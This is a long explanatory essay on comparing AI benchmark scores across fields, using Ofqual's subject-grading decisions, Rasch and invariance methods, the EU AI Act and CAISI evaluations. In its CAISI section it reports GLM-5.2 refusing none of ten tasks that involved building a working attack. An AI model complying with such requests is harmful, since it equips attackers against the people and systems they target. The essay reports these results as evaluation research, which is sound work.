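- Easier grades might not attract more pupils. Physics and biology were about equally hard by the Rasch measure, but biology had almost twice as many A level pupils, 60% of them female, compared with about 20% in physics.

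Ofqual later set four criteria for a compelling case to change how a subject is graded. Several statistical measures had to show severe grading over a number of years, and there had to be persuasive evidence of harm, such as falling entries. Universities and examiners had to find the change acceptable, and its benefits had to outweigh its drawbacks.

### A level sciences and languages, 2018

In November 2018 Ofqual decided not to change the standards of six A levels. Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in A level sciences and modern foreign languages* sets out the evidence, which pointed in different directions:

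| A level | Rasch rank in 2013 and 2017 (1 = hardest) | Trend in entries | University support for easier grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2, 2 | Rising | Weak |
| Chemistry | 3, 3 | Stable | Contradictory |
| Biology | 4, 5 | Slightly down | Mainly at the A/B boundary |
| French | 7, 7 | Falling | Strong |
| German | 8, 8 | Falling | Strong |
| Spanish | 9, 13 | Mostly rising | Very strong |

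The subjects with the strongest support for easier grades had the weakest statistical case for them. French entries had almost halved in a decade, but physics entries had grown even though physics looked harder. Universities were closing Spanish courses while more pupils took Spanish A level, so severe grading was a doubtful explanation for the decline in language degrees.

Ofqual also considered moving all six subjects to average difficulty. In physics and chemistry, this would have meant lowering grade boundaries by 7% to 10% of the total marks, almost a whole grade. Mathematics might then have seemed too hard compared with the sciences. Many examiners believed that easier science grades would damage the subjects' reputation, and some university staff worried that they could no longer pick out the best applicants.

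Instead, Ofqual proposed a rule to stop the six subjects from becoming harder. Exam boards could award slightly more top grades than predicted without special justification, but not fewer. Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* still includes a version of this rule for A* grades.

### GCSE French and German, 2019

A year later Ofqual applied nearly the same criteria to GCSE languages and decided to make French and German easier, but not Spanish. Ofqual's *Grading standards in GCSE French, German and Spanish* reports that French and German had been consistently among the hardest GCSEs. In 2016 French was about a third of a grade harder than the average subject, and German about two fifths. Entries for both had fallen, and most teachers' and university groups supported a change. Spanish was also harder than average overall, but easier than average at A*, and its entries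 were rising.

Researchers also compared pupils' work with an external scale, the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which describes what a learner can do at each level. Grade 4 corresponded to A1, the lowest of the framework's main levels, and grade 7 to the middle of A2. The results were reasonably similar in all three languages. Ofqual concluded that it could relax the grading standards a little and still keep grade 4 within A1.

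The regulator aligned French and German with Spanish because the average difficulty of all subjects was too volatile to use as a target. The three languages also share much of their content and the same assessment rules. Comparing them was much easier than comparing French with physics, but it left part of the original complaint unanswered, because Spanish itself was almost half a grade harder than the average subject in 2016 at what is now grade 4.

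The evidence that severe grading had done harm was weaker than the decision might suggest. A-level language entries had begun to fall while languages were still compulsory at GCSE, and French and German were also declining in other English-speaking countries. Ofqual acknowledged that severe grading might not be the main cause of the decline.

Ofqual built an adjustment into the statistical predictions for 2020, when the pandemic prevented normal exams. The Association for Language Learning (ALL, 2025) dates the later phases of the adjustment to 2023 and 2024. Brylka and He found that by 2024 French ranked 12 places easier at grade 9 than in 2019, and German six places easier. Overall, French was about as hard as before. ALL (2026) reported that French had lost another 6,960 GCSE candidates in a year, and was still asking for a larger adjustment in all three languages.

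### What carries over to AI

AI testers have one clear advantage over Ofqual because they can give a general-purpose model every medical and legal test, including those it does badly on. In Bramley's simulation, the false gap between art and the sciences disappears when every pupil takes every subject.

The problem returns with specialised products. A company may build a legal product because its technology suits legal work, and then have it tested only in law. Its customers will see a result from the product's strongest field, just as art examiners see the work of a pupil who chose art because she was good at it.

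Developers also choose what to train their AI models for, much as schools choose how many hours to give each subject. If all developers concentrate on medicine, the improvement will appear in a single-trait Rasch model as easier medical items. Running every AI model on every test doesn't help, because the training affected them all.

The argument for a common scale is weaker for most buyers of AI than for universities. A university may accept a good grade in either physics or French as a sign that an applicant will do well in economics. A hospital needs a product that works in medicine, and its general ability matters only as far as it affects that work. An insurer that covers both hospitals and law firms is more like a university, because it has to compare results across fields.

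The GCSE languages decision suggests that testers should start with closely related tasks and an outside description of good work. For example, they could write one standard for summarising a document and apply it to clinic letters and witness statements. That standard would not cover diagnosis or legal argument, just as the European language framework offers no way to compare French with physics.

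The way exam boards keep standards steady would be harder to copy. It relies on each year's pupils being about as good as the last year's, once the boards have allowed for earlier attainment. AI models can improve a lot in a year, so a tester who held the pass rate constant would hide the progress. Ofqual also had far more test takers, and could leave out any GCSE subject with fewer than 5,000 entries to get accurate estimates.

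## What goes wrong when regulators rank systems on scores that are not comparable?

Ofqual had years of national exam results when it decided against aligning grading standards across every subject. AI regulators have much less evidence, and none appears to have ranked AI systems across fields by dependability yet. Two practices come close. In the European Union, providers of some medical and legal systems will have to declare their systems' accuracy. In the United States, a government centre already places models on one scale built from tests in several subjects, although that scale measures capability, not dependability.

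### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act has its most detailed testing rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use to state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it. Article 9 requires providers to test each system against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit its purpose. The Act contains no general minimum score or list of approved metrics, but Article 15 directs the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods.

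Two providers can therefore comply by declaring figures that measure very different things. The maker of tumour-detection software might declare the share of real tumours the software finds, while the maker of a research tool for judges might declare the share of the tool's citations that support the text. Scores of 95% for the first and 90% for the second would not show that the medical system is more dependable.

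Medical and legal systems also come under different parts of the Act, with different starting dates:

- **Medical devices** come under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The high-risk rules apply to these products from 2 August 2028.
- **Systems for courts** come under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in settling disputes out of court. The rules apply from 2 December 2027.

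Both dates are later than lawmakers first planned, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A research tool for a private law firm would usually fall outside the entry on courts, so even after 2028 the declared figures will leave out much of the legal market.

### One scale for several subjects

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US measurement standards agency NIST, tests AI models but does not license them. It began as the AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

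In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, CAISI (2026) built its scale as follows:

1. It tested models in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with controlled computing budgets and the same kind of supporting software.
2. It fitted a Rasch model that gives each AI model a single ability for all five subjects.
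3. It gave each subject equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject.
4. It converted the abilities into points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. One unit of log-odds is therefore about 174 points.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this evaluation, but the results show how the scale works:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
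|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Three mathematics tests | 96% to 100% | 96% to 97% | 0 to 3 |
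| **Points on CAISI's scale** | **1,260** | **800** | **460** |

A gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. The difference looks smaller in percentages because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99% and 61% of the time, for an average of 80%. Calculated from these averages, its odds are only four times as high.

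A model can score high on this scale without being dependable. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the capabilities of several US models with some of their safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It reported safety results separately, and those for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, were mixed. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

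A dependability scale of the same kind would need a single trait to underlie results like these, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two across eight safety benchmarks.

### Criticism of CAISI's scale

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected that three benchmarks explained the large gap and that each had a weakness. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. Brand and Lambert also argued that CAISI's simple test software understates what models can do with the coding tools their developers train them to use.

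Other scales show a different trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar scale from the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Lambert put the lag at three to seven months since early 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap has stayed roughly constant on an index from Artificial Analysis, while CAISI's chart shows it widening.

CAISI had answered part of this criticism in the evaluation itself, writing that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and so did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek's model did badly. *How far behind are open models?* gives CAISI's estimate some support. It puts the best models with downloadable weights 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half.

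Brand and Lambert correctly trace the gap between the two models to three benchmarks, where it is at least 33 percentage points, compared with at most 7 on the others. But a mathematics test on which both models score above 95% leaves little room for a difference, so harder tests were bound to account for most of the gap. Choosing benchmarks in advance prevents cherry-picking, but somebody still has to decide which subjects to include and how much each counts. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, two months later, did not include an abstract reasoning benchmark. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already warned that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models cover.

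CAISI compares general-purpose models with one another, not medical products with legal ones. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST is also developing a separate platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. A regulator that went further and ranked medical and legal systems together on dependability could make several errors.

### Equal systems, different questions

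Suppose two AI assistants for insurance companies, A and B, are equally dependable. Each passes 90% of medical items and 70% of legal ones. A's customers mostly deal with health claims and B's mostly deal with lawsuits, so A's tester uses 80% medical items and B's tester uses 80% legal items. Their scores are:

- A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86
- B: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74

The whole 12-point gap comes from the mix of items. The share of medical items differs by 60 percentage points, and the pass rates for medical and other items differ by 20 points, which gives 0.6 × 20 = 12.

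Testing more items does not solve the problem. With 500 items per system, the gap is already about five standard errors, so a significance test would strongly indicate a difference in quality that doesn't exist. With 5,000 items, the evidence for that difference would look even stronger.

A's score of 86 and B's score of 74 are each good estimates of how the system performs for its own customers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The scores of A and B describe different populations, so ranking one above the other makes no sense.

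The same problem can arise within one subject. NIST analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond and found that the chemistry questions were particularly hard compared with those in physics and biology. Most models would score lower on a version of the test with more chemistry questions.

It would also be hard to make two tests equally difficult by asking experts to rate the questions. The difficulty labels GPQA's question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. A panel of doctors and lawyers could therefore match their questions carefully and still produce two tests that are unequally hard for AI.

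### A better system with a lower score

The mix of items can also put the better system last. Suppose B's developer improves it by three percentage points in both fields, so it now passes 93% of medical items and 73% of legal ones. B is better than A at both kinds of work, but its score is still much lower:

0.2 × 93 + 0.8 × 73 = 77

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The HalluHard example involves the same kind of error, ranking GPT-5.2 below Claude Opus 4.5 by comparing a medical result for one with a legal result for the other.

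B would need another nine points in each field to match A's score of 86, which is impossible because its medical pass rate would be 102%. Even if B passed every medical item, it would have to pass 82.5% of the legal items to match A. A regulator that gave contracts to the highest scorer would reject B for years while B's developer made it steadily better than A.

If both systems were scored on the same mix of medicine and law, B would lead by three points whatever the proportions, because it is three points better in each field. If A were better in medicine and B in law, the proportions would decide which ranked higher, even with the same mix for both.

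### One pass mark for two fields

A regulator might avoid ranking altogether and set a single pass mark. Suppose it requires 80% in both fields, and a typical system passes 90% of medical items and 70% of legal ones only because the legal items are harder. On the log-odds scale, the legal items are harder by 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35. A score of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. If medical items have a difficulty of 0, the two requirements are:

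| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Trait level needed to pass | 1.39 | 2.74 |
| Medical score of a system at that level | 80% | 94% |
| Legal score of a system at that level | 51% | 80% |

The regulator would hold medical systems to a lower standard than legal ones, approving medical systems that could answer only half the legal items and rejecting legal systems that could answer 93% of the medical ones. If trait levels in both fields were normally distributed around the typical system with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 91% of medical systems would pass but only 18% of legal ones.

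These figures assume that the test items cause the whole gap, which the scores alone can't establish. If systems are less dependable in law, the regulator wants a lower approval rate there. Even if the tests were equally hard, a shared pass mark would suit both fields only if failures in each did equal harm. The EU's approach largely avoids this error by requiring each provider's thresholds to suit its system's purpose, but its approvals don't show that a medical system and a legal one met the same standard.

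### Twenty models in ten categories

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) contains a real example of a pooled ranking. The ranking is based on tests from mid-2025 and covers ten categories of harm, including misinformation, self-harm and illegal activities. Contreras works at Aymara, the company whose software generated the prompts and scored the answers.

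The software wrote 25 prompts per category, and Contreras removed 24 of the 250 because the marking was inconsistent. A human rater checked 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the software on 93% of them. Each model's overall score is the plain average of its ten category scores.

The overall scores ranged from 52.4% for Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5, a difference of 34 points. The category averages varied about twice as much, from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation, while Haiku scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. If their developers had published only these scores, the lowest-ranked model would have looked twice as safe as the highest-ranked.

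Comparing the models' overall scores is much sounder because every model answered the same prompts. Contreras still found no significant difference between any two models, partly because the test treated each model's ten category scores as repeated measurements of one quantity. It therefore counted the large differences between categories as random noise.

An analyst can remove the differences between categories by comparing the models within each category and then averaging the results. With the published summary figures, this lowers the gap needed for significance from about 41 points to about 21. By that threshold, Haiku is clearly safer than Command R on this test. The order of the top six models still means little because they are within about three points of one another.

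The ranking has no separate results for medicine and law. Its "unqualified professional advice" category combines medical, psychological, legal and financial questions, with only 20 prompts left after the removals. The average score was 53.8%. Under the category's policy, responses should include a clear disclaimer and avoid making high-stakes recommendations as a licensed expert would. A correct diagnosis without a disclaimer could fail, so the category does not test medical or legal accuracy.

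### What developers would do about it

Once a ranking affects sales or approvals, developers have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise their scores. In the example of the two insurance assistants, B's developer could gain three points by improving the system by three points in both fields. It could gain the same three points, perhaps without any engineering, by persuading the tester to replace legal items that make up 15% of the test with medical ones.

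The results from Contreras suggest that a developer that could choose its own categories could raise its score by more than the gap between the best and worst models. The average model scored 93% on the three easiest categories and 46% on the three hardest.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI testing, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One of its examples is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking of AI companies. The chapter attributes a jump in scores after the first edition to companies learning what the index measured and adjusting their disclosures.

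Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train for them, but developers can still learn about the questions from the scores by submitting many versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the result. One remedy is the Ladder algorithm, in which the tester publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin plus random noise. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the questions.

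Secret questions don't remove the incentive if developers know the mix. Suppose a test has 80% medical items, but customers use the product equally for medical and legal work. With a month's effort, a developer can raise its medical pass rate by 5 points or its legal pass rate by 10:

| Where the developer spends the month | Gain in test score | Gain for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4.0 | 2.5 |
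| Law | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The developer will choose medicine, although work on law would help customers twice as much. The textbook chapter suggests keeping the mix private as well and varying it at random. A regulator that did this would have to use the same mix for all the systems it ranked together. If each system had its own random mix, differences like the one between 86 and 74 would return.

Developers' published results already look better than independent ones. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with one that was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written. These gaps show how much a developer could gain if a regulator accepted its choice of benchmarks. They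 don't prove that either company tuned its model to public tests, because the companies' tests and CAISI's also covered different tasks.

Governments are starting to commission tests that developers have not seen. The data-labelling company Scale AI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the data had to be held back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors or bias. If a secret test covered both medicine and law, they also couldn't check whether the legal part was harder.

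### The case for a common ranking

Despite these errors, people have good reasons to want a single ranking. Few hospital managers or members of parliament have time to study dozens of benchmarks, and a lawmaker may need to know whether AI is becoming more dependable overall. Single benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for its index, which combines many benchmarks so that people can compare models released years apart.

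Separate scores can also hide poor systems. In the evaluation by Contreras, 12 of the 20 models scored 100% in at least one category, so their developers could truthfully have advertised a perfect safety result. One of those models ranked 19th overall and scored 8.7% in another category. Buyers would have seen its poor overall result if developers had been required to publish an average.

If regulators publish no summary, buyers may make their own, as universities do when they add up A level grades from different subjects. An official ranking would at least have published weights that people could dispute. Brand and Lambert could trace the gap on CAISI's scale to three benchmarks because CAISI had published a table of results.

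These arguments are strong for a summary of general-purpose models that have all taken the same tests, but much weaker for specialised products. When CAISI had only some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the security benchmark, it could estimate the rest from the tasks the model had attempted and from other models' results. A diagnostic assistant that has never been tested on legal tasks has no legal results to estimate from, so a regulator would have to assume how well it would do on them to include it in a common ranking.

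## What can be compared when invariance fails?

When a questionnaire fails the test for scalar invariance, many researchers conclude they can't compare the groups' averages. Others think the test is too strict, or that valid comparisons don't depend on it. If these critics are right, the mismatch between medical and legal scores may matter less than the theory suggests.

### Is invariance necessary?

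Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, based their criticism on international surveys of values. When a country's average is close to the lowest or highest possible answer, its answers bunch together there. This changes the correlations between questions even if people everywhere understand the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues therefore consider a failed invariance test inconclusive, and repeated the argument with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*.

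AI scores also have a ceiling. Under the Rasch model, one more unit of the trait raises a system's score from 50% to 73% on hard legal items but only from 95% to 98% on easy medical ones. In a factor model, this would appear as a difference in loadings, although the items discriminate equally well.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that there are versions of factor analysis for answers with only a few categories. IRT serves the same purpose for answers marked right or wrong, and in this example it would give equal discriminations. The ceiling is therefore a good reason to use IRT for AI scores, but not to ignore a failed invariance test.

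Welzel and colleagues also argue that failures of invariance don't matter because the scores still relate to other variables as expected. Suppose that, in both medicine and law, products with scores 10 points higher receive a fifth fewer complaints. This supports using each score within its own field. But the pattern would be the same if a strict judge had lowered every legal score by 10 points, so it doesn't show that a legal 70 is worse than a medical 80. Comparing the number of complaints directly would help only if patients and law firms' clients were equally likely to complain. Meuleman and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that checking a score against outside variables already assumes comparability. They also give two examples in which failures of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

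In *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) argue that researchers can justify treating items as equal across groups even when they know this isn't quite true. When items work differently in different groups, researchers can define the difference between the groups in several reasonable ways, and the data can't show which is right. An item that is harder for one group may also be a legitimate part of what the test should measure, so dropping it changes the test.

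This argument is convincing when all the models take the same test. Suppose a hospital picks 200 tasks that represent its work, and models A and B do all of them. Even if some tasks favour A's model family, the hospital can reasonably choose the model with the higher total, because it cares about the total. The same reasoning supports ranking general-purpose models on a fixed mix of medical and legal tasks, if buyers want that mix. It doesn't support comparing a medical product with a legal product when the two have taken no test in common.

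### When only some items differ

Many researchers take a middle position and compare groups using only the items that seem to work equally well in both. Suppose a tester wants to know how much worse a set of general-purpose AI models is at legal work than at medical work. The tester writes six matched pairs of tasks, each with a medical and a legal version, and the models do all twelve. In four pairs, the average log-odds of success are 0.4 lower in law. In the other two, they are 1.6 and 2.2 lower.

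The partial invariance method gives an answer of 0.4:

1. The analyst fits a statistical model in which the two versions of every pair are equally hard, but the AI models' average trait level can differ between the fields.
2. The analyst finds the pair that fits worst and lets its two versions differ in difficulty.
3. The analyst repeats this until the fit is acceptable.
4. The remaining pairs determine the difference in average trait level.

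Here the analyst would drop the constraint for the pair with a gap of 2.2, then for the one with 1.6. The remaining four pairs all have a gap of 0.4. The method assumes that most pairs are equally hard and that the analyst has found the exceptions.

The alignment method automates the search, which is useful when there are dozens of groups. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, describe how it works for answers marked right or wrong:

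1. The analyst estimates every item's properties separately in each group, as if all the groups had the same average and spread of trait levels.
2. For any other averages and spreads, a formula gives the item properties that would fit the answers equally well.
3. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that minimise the total difference in item properties between groups. The total counts each difference by roughly its square root, which favours a few large differences over many medium-sized ones.
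4. The analyst compares the resulting averages and checks which items still differ.

In the example with six pairs, the choice of the square root decides the answer:

| Assumed gap in trait level | Differences left over | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Four of 0, then 1.2 and 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 (the average of the six gaps) | Four of −0.5, then 0.7 and 1.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

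Alignment chooses 0.4 because it has the smaller sum of square roots. An analyst who minimised the squares would choose 0.9.

The better figure depends on why the last two pairs differ. If their legal versions have faulty answer keys, 0.4 is right, but if they require models to reconcile conflicting court decisions, as lawyers often have to, 0.9 is a better summary of legal work. Someone who knows the law has to judge which is the case. Robitzsch and Lüdtke likewise see no general reason to prefer partial invariance or alignment to the alternatives.

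Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that both methods also fail if most items share the same flaw. As a rough rule, they trust the results if no more than 25% of the item properties differ between groups, and they recommend simulations if more do.

One study tested the alignment method on 17 civics questions that 14-year-olds in 14 countries answered in 1999 and 2009. Metric and scalar invariance both clearly failed. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds (which correspond to difficulty) and 11% of the loadings still differed, for an average of 22%. Simulations based on these results suggested that the countries' averages were comparable.

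This method may be less suitable for AI tests. Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty shifted in roughly a third to a half of translated questions, and that discrimination was even less consistent. In the civics test, by contrast, the loadings were the more stable part. Matched medical and legal tasks would probably differ more than translations do.

### Two products with the same score

Alignment compares the averages of groups, but buyers usually compare individual products. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even full scalar invariance is not enough for this. Scalar invariance guarantees that two equally dependable systems have the same expected score, but buyers need to infer in the other direction, from scores to dependability.

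A very high score on a noisy test is probably partly luck, so the best estimate of the system's trait level is closer to the average for its group. If legal systems have a lower average, or the legal test is noisier, the same score can imply a different trait level in each field. The expected trait level of the legal system minus that of the medical one is

κ(1 − ω_L) + (ω_L − ω_M) × C

Here κ (kappa) is the average trait level of legal systems minus that of medical ones, and C is the shared score minus the medical average, converted to trait units. The two omegas are the reliabilities of the legal and medical tests, meaning the share of each test's score variation that comes from the trait.

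Suppose legal systems are on average 0.5 units less dependable, the reliabilities are 0.6 in law and 0.9 in medicine, and two products both score one unit above the medical average. The formula gives −0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.5, so the legal product is probably half a unit less dependable even though both have the same score. If both tests had a reliability of 0.95, the difference would be only 0.025 units. Sočan concludes that the problem is often small when both tests are highly reliable, a good reason to use long tests.

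### Four practical remedies

Testers who can't establish scalar invariance can still make some comparisons, if they change the test or report the results differently:

| Remedy | Two systems in one field | One system in two fields, or a medical system against a legal one | One pass mark or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | Yes | For those tasks only | For those tasks only |
| Professional baseline | Yes | Relative to doctors and lawyers | "As good as a professional" |
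| Common scales of demand | Yes | If the ratings mean the same in both fields | If the ratings mean the same in both fields |
| Profile by field | Yes | No | Separate pass marks only |

#### Tasks that occur in both fields

Doctors and lawyers both have to cite sources correctly, summarise documents and notice when information is missing. A tester could give each system a set of documents, ask a question, and check whether each citation supports its statement. Supplying the documents would remove the effect of web search, which greatly changed Fan and colleagues' medical and legal results.

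The tester could also write both versions from one template. In the medical document, patients over 65 might need half the usual dose unless a specialist approves the full one. In the legal document, tenants over 65 might need twice the usual notice unless a court approves the shorter period. Both versions require the same reasoning, and the rules are invented, so no model can have memorised them.

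Each task would need several wordings. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) gave seven small language models eight tasks in their original wording and in many variations. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the model scored systematically higher or lower on the original wording than on the variations, by as much as 15 percentage points.

If general-purpose models did equally well on the medical and legal versions of a test, the tester could reasonably assume that the versions were equally hard. That assumption is easier to defend for one narrow skill than for medicine and law as a whole. Buyers could then compare a legal product with a medical one on that skill.

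#### Doctors and lawyers as a baseline

Testers can also give the same items to qualified professionals and subtract their results. In the Rasch model with a term for the judge's severity, both the item's difficulty (δ) and the severity (α) cancel out:

(θ_system − δ − α) − (θ_professional − δ − α) = θ_system − θ_professional

Suppose a medical AI system gets 80% where doctors get 85%, and a legal AI system gets 70% where lawyers get 65%. The medical system is 0.35 below the doctors in log-odds, and the legal system is 0.23 above the lawyers. The legal system therefore does better relative to its profession, despite its lower score. It may still be less dependable in absolute terms, because doctors may be more dependable than lawyers. But a hospital or law firm deciding whether to give a task to a person or an AI system may care most about the relative result.

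The calculation assumes that each item is as hard for people as for AI, which is often false. The more very long documents a test includes, for example, the more it might favour AI over lawyers. The items should therefore be a fair sample of the profession's real work. The judge should also not know which answers came from people.

Good human baselines are rare and expensive. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that many use small samples or convenience samples, give people and models different questions, or leave out the margin of error. Paying ten oncologists $500 an hour to answer 100 questions each, at six minutes a question, would cost $50,000.

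Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI with the world's population instead. An item that a share p of people could answer has the level −log_B(p). If B is 10, an item that 1% of people could answer is at level 2. Few tests have worldwide data, so the team uses a language model to estimate the worldwide success rate from the results and demographics of the people who took the test.

This may work for reasoning, but it is doubtful for specialised knowledge. Perhaps one person in 100,000 could answer a certain question about Luxembourg's civil code, mainly because few people live in Luxembourg. That would put the question at level 5, yet a model trained on the civil code could answer it easily. Professionals are a better baseline for medical and legal work.

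#### Common scales of demand

A cheaper way to put different tests on one scale is to rate what each item requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a system for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels):

1. The team wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with three example items per level.
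2. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.
3. The team tested 15 language models on the items.
4. For each demand, they selected the items on which no other demand was higher, and estimated the level at which a model had a 50% chance of success. That level is the model's ability.

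Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the selected items correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest items many times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Using ability instead of accuracy solves one problem with comparing medical and legal scores, because the result no longer depends on the mix of easy and hard items.

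The scales also cover features that could make a legal test harder than a medical one. One of the 18 scales, volume, rates how long a competent person would need for the task. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a four-option multiple-choice question.

To compare medicine with law, an analyst has to assume that the demand ratings mean the same thing in both. ADeLe has a single scale for applied knowledge, which covers medicine, law, business, engineering and other subjects. If a medical item and a legal item are both at level 4, the analyst treats their knowledge demands as equal. The ratings thus supply the constant that the answers alone can't determine. Agreement between raters doesn't prove the assumption, because they might all underestimate how hard legal questions are. Zhou and colleagues found that demand ratings predicted success on unfamiliar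 benchmarks better than other methods did, which gives the assumption some indirect support.

A 50% chance of success is also too low a standard for dependable work. Suppose two systems both have an ability of 4.3, meaning they succeed half the time at that level of demand. As demand rises, the first system's log-odds of success fall by 3 per level and the second's by 1.5. The first system succeeds at least 95% of the time up to level 3.3, but the second does so only up to level 2.3. A buyer should ask for the 95% level as well as the ability.

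ADeLe measures what a system can do, but dependability also includes tendencies, such as refusing improper requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to these tendencies, which it calls propensities.

#### A profile by field

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate result for each field and each kind of failure. For example, a system might hallucinate in 6% of medical claims and 9% of legal ones, and comply with 1% of improper medical requests and 4% of improper legal ones. The report should also give the number of test items, who or what judged the answers, the date, and the results of a few well-known general-purpose models on the same test. A law firm could then check whether a specialised product beats a general one at legal work, without comparing either with a medical product.

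Some buyers would still average the numbers, but a profile would at least show them when the ranking depends on the weights they choose.

### How reproducible is an average of two fields?

If people do average medical and legal results, they need to know how much the average would change with other questions or other fields. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, answers this by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. In an invented example, many systems each answer 500 items in each of two fields, scored 0 or 1:

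| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.010 | Some systems do better in every field |
| Field | 0.020 | Some fields produce higher scores for every system |
| System by field | 0.006 | Some systems are relatively strong in one field |
| Item residual | 0.20 | Differences between single items, and luck |

The square roots of these variances are standard deviations, so systems typically differ by about 10 percentage points and fields by about 14.

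Averaging over two fields halves the variances for field and for system by field, and averaging over 1,000 items divides the item residual by 1,000. To rank the systems, a tester can ignore the field variance, because it moves every system's score by the same amount. The generalizability coefficient shows how reproducible the ranking is:

0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.006/2 + 0.20/1,000) = 0.76

If the tester repeated the exercise with two other fields, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of about 0.76.

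The level of a score is less reproducible because it also depends on which fields the tester chose. The index of dependability, Φ (phi), counts the field variance as error:

Φ = 0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 0.020/2 + 0.006/2 + 0.20/1,000) = 0.43

Here, Φ shows that only 43% of the variance in the average scores comes from the systems' general quality. Despite its name, it does not measure how dependable an AI system is. Whether a system reached a pass mark of 75% on such an average would depend partly on which fields were included.

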